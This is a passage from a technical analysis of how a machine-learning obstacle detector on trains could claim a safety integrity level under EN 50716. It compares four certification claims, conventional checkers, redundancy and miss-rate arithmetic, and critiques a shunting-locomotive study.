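CENELEC lists approved combinations of techniques. If a supplier chooses one, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developers applied it correctly. For SIL 1 and SIL 2, the approved combination is defensive programming, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one technique from a short list. If a supplier justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A supplier could use the approved combination for the program around the network, but would still have to justify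 the network itself, and would have little to cite in support, since CENELEC wrote in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice had emerged.

The draft amendment of April 2026 leaves the recommendations in row 13 unchanged. Much of its new text concerns tools that help people write, test and document software, including generative AI. CENELEC clarifies that the table applies to functions that run in service, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft test cases without justifying it under row 13. Row 13 still applies to the obstacle detector, which runs in service.

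The guidance attached to row 13 of the draft describes machine learning as a software structure that learns its behaviour from training data, which places the trained network within the software architecture. An assessor therefore has good grounds to reject a supplier's argument that the network's weights are application data, like the track layout loaded into a signalling computer, and that training merely produces them.

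The enquiry on the draft closed on 26 June 2026, but CENELEC does not appear to have announced a result by early October. A catalogue entry for the draft gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date, and suppliers have to work with the 2023 text until then. The amendment is unlikely to change the level that can be claimed for the detector, because it adds no technical requirements.

### Four possible claims

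In the earlier budget example, the duty holder tolerates just under 10⁻⁵ unsafe failures per hour, which makes obstacle detection a SIL 1 function. The detector misses 5 × 10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour. The supplier could make any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Likely reason for rejection | Must misses count as random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SIL for the network; full responsibility on a simple conventional checker | The checker meets the SIL alone and is independent of the network | The checker can't tell when "clear track" is wrong | No |
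| A SIL for the computer and code; a separate miss probability for the network | Standard evidence for the computer and code; representative tests of the frozen network | No SIL measure controlled how the network got its weights | Yes, if the supplier claims a SIL for the whole function |
| A SIL for the whole function through its architecture | The rate at which all channels miss together; measures against shared weaknesses | The channels miss the same obstacles | Yes, if the claim relies on multiplying miss probabilities |
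| A SIL for the network itself | A rigorous process for data, training and verification; a low enough miss rate | Nobody can trace or review the weights | No |

### A conventional checker

Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor outside the network that detects dangerous situations and either stops the software or substitutes a safe output. Developers can then treat the network as non-safety-related, and the monitor takes over the network's original SIL. Developers must show that the two are sufficiently independent and remove any cause that could make both fail or let a failure spread between them. EN 50716 recommends a similar technique, the safety bag, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Treating the network this way also fits row 13 best, because EN 50716 doesn't advise against machine learning in software at basic integrity.

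A checker works well when it can identify a dangerous output from the output alone. For instance, if a network proposes a speed, a few lines of conventional code can compare it with the speed limit and block anything higher. The obstacle detector's dangerous output is "clear track", which is also the correct output nearly all the time, so a checker can establish that it is wrong only by independently detecting the obstacle.

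The checker therefore has to be a second obstacle detector with a simpler task, such as a laser scanner that stops the train whenever something taller than 30 centimetres is on the track ahead. The scanner's range would then limit the train's speed. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs nearly 450 metres to stop from 90 km/h, even with no reaction time. If the scanner is reliable only up to 100 metres, the train has to stay below about 43 km/h.

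A conventional checker may also miss too many obstacles. With one encounter every 2,000 hours, the SIL 1 limit allows it to miss at most 2% of them, before any allowance for hardware failures. The Bremen study cites reports that neither learned nor conventional image processing was likely to achieve a lower miss rate. As with the network, it would also be unclear whether the checker's misses count as random or systematic failures, because a bug-free program can still fail to detect a person in poor light. The supplier needs a checker whose task is simple enough to specify and test completely.

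The supplier also can't take credit for obstacles the network detects without giving it a safety role. Suppose the function has to meet the SIL 3 target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from the first worked example. If the checker has full responsibility, it has to deal with an obstacle every 2,000 hours and may miss at most one in 10,000. If the supplier assumes that the network catches 99% of obstacles, the checker is needed only once every 200,000 hours and may miss up to one in 100. This is easier to achieve, but the safety case then relies on the network's 99% detection rate and on its independence from the checker.

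For the same reason, the network must not be able to overrule the checker. If the network can cancel a stop that the scanner triggered for a clump of weeds, it could also wrongly cancel one triggered for a person. The network can still slow the train early for obstacles beyond the scanner's range, but it can't prevent the scanner's false alarms from stopping the train.

### A SIL for the code and a probability for the network

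Braband and Schäbe's two-part safety case leads to this claim. Their minimum requirements include validating the function within the system that will use it, running a trial period in service, and keeping validation data separate from training data.

The detector meets the numerical limit because its hardware, which fails dangerously 10⁻⁸ times per hour, adds almost nothing to the misses. If the 1% miss rate comes from 100 misses in 10,000 representative encounters, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss probability is below about 1.2%. That gives roughly 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is still within the limit.

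Whether the whole function meets SIL 1 depends on how the assessor classifies the misses. If they are random, a sufficiently low rate is enough, and the process evidence for the code covers the systematic faults. If they are systematic, the assessor will ask which SIL 1 measures controlled them. The process evidence doesn't show this because it leaves out the weights, so the assessor could accept all the numbers and still reject the claim.

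The supplier could make a narrower claim that does not depend on whether the network's misses are classified as random or systematic failures. It could state that the computer and its program meet SIL 1, and that the frozen network misses fewer than 1.2% of obstacles on a particular line under listed conditions. But the risk analysis requires a SIL for the function, and this claim does not give the duty holder one.

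### A SIL through architecture

Besides additional channels, Thomas and Conrad suggest monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, as well as plausibility checks against maps, satellite positioning and measurements of distance travelled. A map could reveal that a network has missed a buffer stop, but not that it has missed a person who has just climbed over the fence.

Morikawa and Matsubara propose using three or more redundant components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. They borrow from the car standard ISO 26262, which treats three or more independent faults as a safe fault that needs no further measures. They believe wrong outputs from three independent networks could be treated the same way.

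Their paper also gives an assessor a reason to refuse the claim. Apart from a decomposition rule in ISO 26262, they know of no method for lowering a component's level after the risk analysis. Each of the three networks may therefore still need measures against systematic failures at the original level, which the redundancy was supposed to avoid.

In the low-sun example, adding a second, similar channel reduces the probability of a miss from 1% to only 0.64%, so the function stays in the SIL 1 band. A supplier can measure the rate at which both channels miss without classifying the misses as random or systematic. But the supplier can claim SIL 3 by multiplying the two channels' miss probabilities only if the misses are independent and, under the Bremen study's interpretation of EN 50129, random.

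### A SIL for the network itself

For this claim, the supplier has to develop the network with the rigour that the SIL requires. Morikawa and Matsubara assess how well four methods for explaining or testing learned models could help to specify requirements, check the implementation against them, test the internal structure and manage quality. None of the four fully covers any of these activities. LIME, for example, explains individual outputs, which helps somewhat to test the internal structure, but there are far too many situations to examine them all. Morikawa and Matsubara rate their own documented training process as fully capable, but only for managing quality.

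EN 50716 is especially hard to satisfy at SIL 3 and SIL 4 because it makes traceability mandatory. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, traceability is highly recommended, and a supplier may justify an alternative. Thomas and Conrad suggest using explanation methods to identify which parts of a network help to meet each requirement. This might restore some traceability, but an assessor would have to decide whether it is enough. Thomas and Conrad estimate that a single component could achieve only basic integrity or perhaps an initial SIL.

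Operating experience is unlikely to supply the missing evidence, because Braband and Schäbe cite 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, and the detector would miss about 15 obstacles in that time.

### Why the rate alone does not make the detector SIL 1

The detector's 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour lie within the SIL 1 band, but this doesn't demonstrate SIL 1, because the bands are for converting a tolerable rate into a required level. The detector might not even meet the numerical requirement. If the customer had set SIL 1 by judgement, then under Abbott Risk Consulting's guidance the supplier would have to demonstrate the strictest rate in the band, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the detector's miss rate is five times that.

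The rate also depends on how rare obstacles are. The table keeps the miss probability at 1% and changes only the railway.

| One obstacle every | Misses per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |
| 2,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 20,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 200,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

If the rate alone determined the SIL, a fence that made obstacles rarer could raise a detector from SIL 1 to SIL 3 with no change to the detector itself. An assessor might therefore refuse to count the rarity of obstacles towards the TFFR and judge the detector only by its 1% miss probability. The supplier could reply that a miss can occur only when an obstacle is present, so the detector's weakness endangers nobody while the track is clear.

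Whether the supplier should include the encounter rate depends on which event the TFFR limits. If the TFFR limits how often a train runs on towards an obstacle without braking, the supplier is right to include it. But if the duty holder has already allowed for the rarity of obstacles when setting the TFFR, the supplier would be counting that rarity twice.

Suppose the duty holder accepts one unbraked approach in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The risk analysis assumes that the detector fails when its camera stops working, and that staff take 20 hours on average to notice. With one obstacle every 2,000 hours, the train has about a 1% chance of meeting one during those 20 hours. The duty holder can therefore accept camera failures 100 times as often as unbraked approaches, and sets the TFFR at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

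The supplier then compares the network's 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour with this TFFR and finds that the detector passes. But every miss is an unbraked approach, so the train makes 50 times as many unbraked approaches as the duty holder accepts. The duty holder can prevent this mistake by writing down which event the TFFR counts and which encounter rate the risk analysis assumed. A target per encounter, like safe.trAIn's 1%, also makes the mistake less likely because the supplier doesn't need the encounter rate to show compliance.

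### The shunting locomotive

In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) claim that their design raises a shunting locomotive's control system with machine vision from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The locomotive has a single-channel control system that follows shunting signals, machine vision that also looks for obstacles, and a separate safety device. A driver can take over.

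The claim comes from a model with eight states, which differ in which of these three subsystems have failed. The model labels the locomotive SIL 3 while all three are working. The mean time in that state is

T = 1 ÷ (λ_SD + λ_C + λ_MV),

where the three terms are the failure rates of the safety device, the control system and the machine vision. The paper sets the first at 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the other two were each 10⁻⁵ per hour, the locomotive would spend about 50,000 hours on average at SIL 3 before something failed.

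The formula calculates how long the equipment keeps working, but it doesn't show whether SIL 3 is justified. Under the railway standards, a function's SIL accounts for its expected failures, so a locomotive function doesn't lose its SIL when a part breaks.

The calculation also leaves out misclassifications. If the network overlooks a worker crouching between wagons while all the equipment is working, no subsystem has failed and the locomotive stays in the SIL 3 state. The example detector would miss 5 × 10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour in that state, 50 times the most lenient SIL 3 limit.

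The model includes undetected failures of the machine vision, and an analyst could count misses among them. However, the published formulas assume that monitoring detects nearly all failures. Shubinsky and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the system checks the control program's sequence of instructions and regularly compares the control system's outputs with those of the machine vision. The comparison can work for shunting signals, which appear in both, but it can't reveal a missed worker because the signalling data contain no information about people on the track.

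They also propose testing the cameras on mapped signals, equipment cabinets and masts. If the machine vision misses a mapped mast, the lens may be dirty or the camera broken. But a network could recognise every mast on the line and still miss the worker. Trackside cameras would provide a better check because they may see the worker from the opposite direction. They cover only some places, though, and their networks may have the same weaknesses as the one on board.

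Elsewhere, Shubinsky and colleagues are more cautious. Trials of prototypes showed that such systems can't be fully trusted to protect trains without an operator, and they estimate that it would take over 100 years of testing to observe one dangerous failure at a SIL 2 rate. To reduce misses, their general design for automatic trains has the onboard equipment raise many false alarms. A remote driver who supervises several locomotives clears these alarms so that a plastic bag doesn't block the line, but this gives the driver more work. The design also requires the machine vision to meet SIL 4, but the paper doesn't explain how a trained network could do so.

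Shubinsky and colleagues report no certificate for the locomotive. In 2022, Braband and Schäbe wrote that nobody had yet produced a safety case for artificial intelligence with sole responsibility for a safety decision. The locomotive also relies on a separate safety device and a driver who can take over, so it would not be a counterexample even if it were certified.
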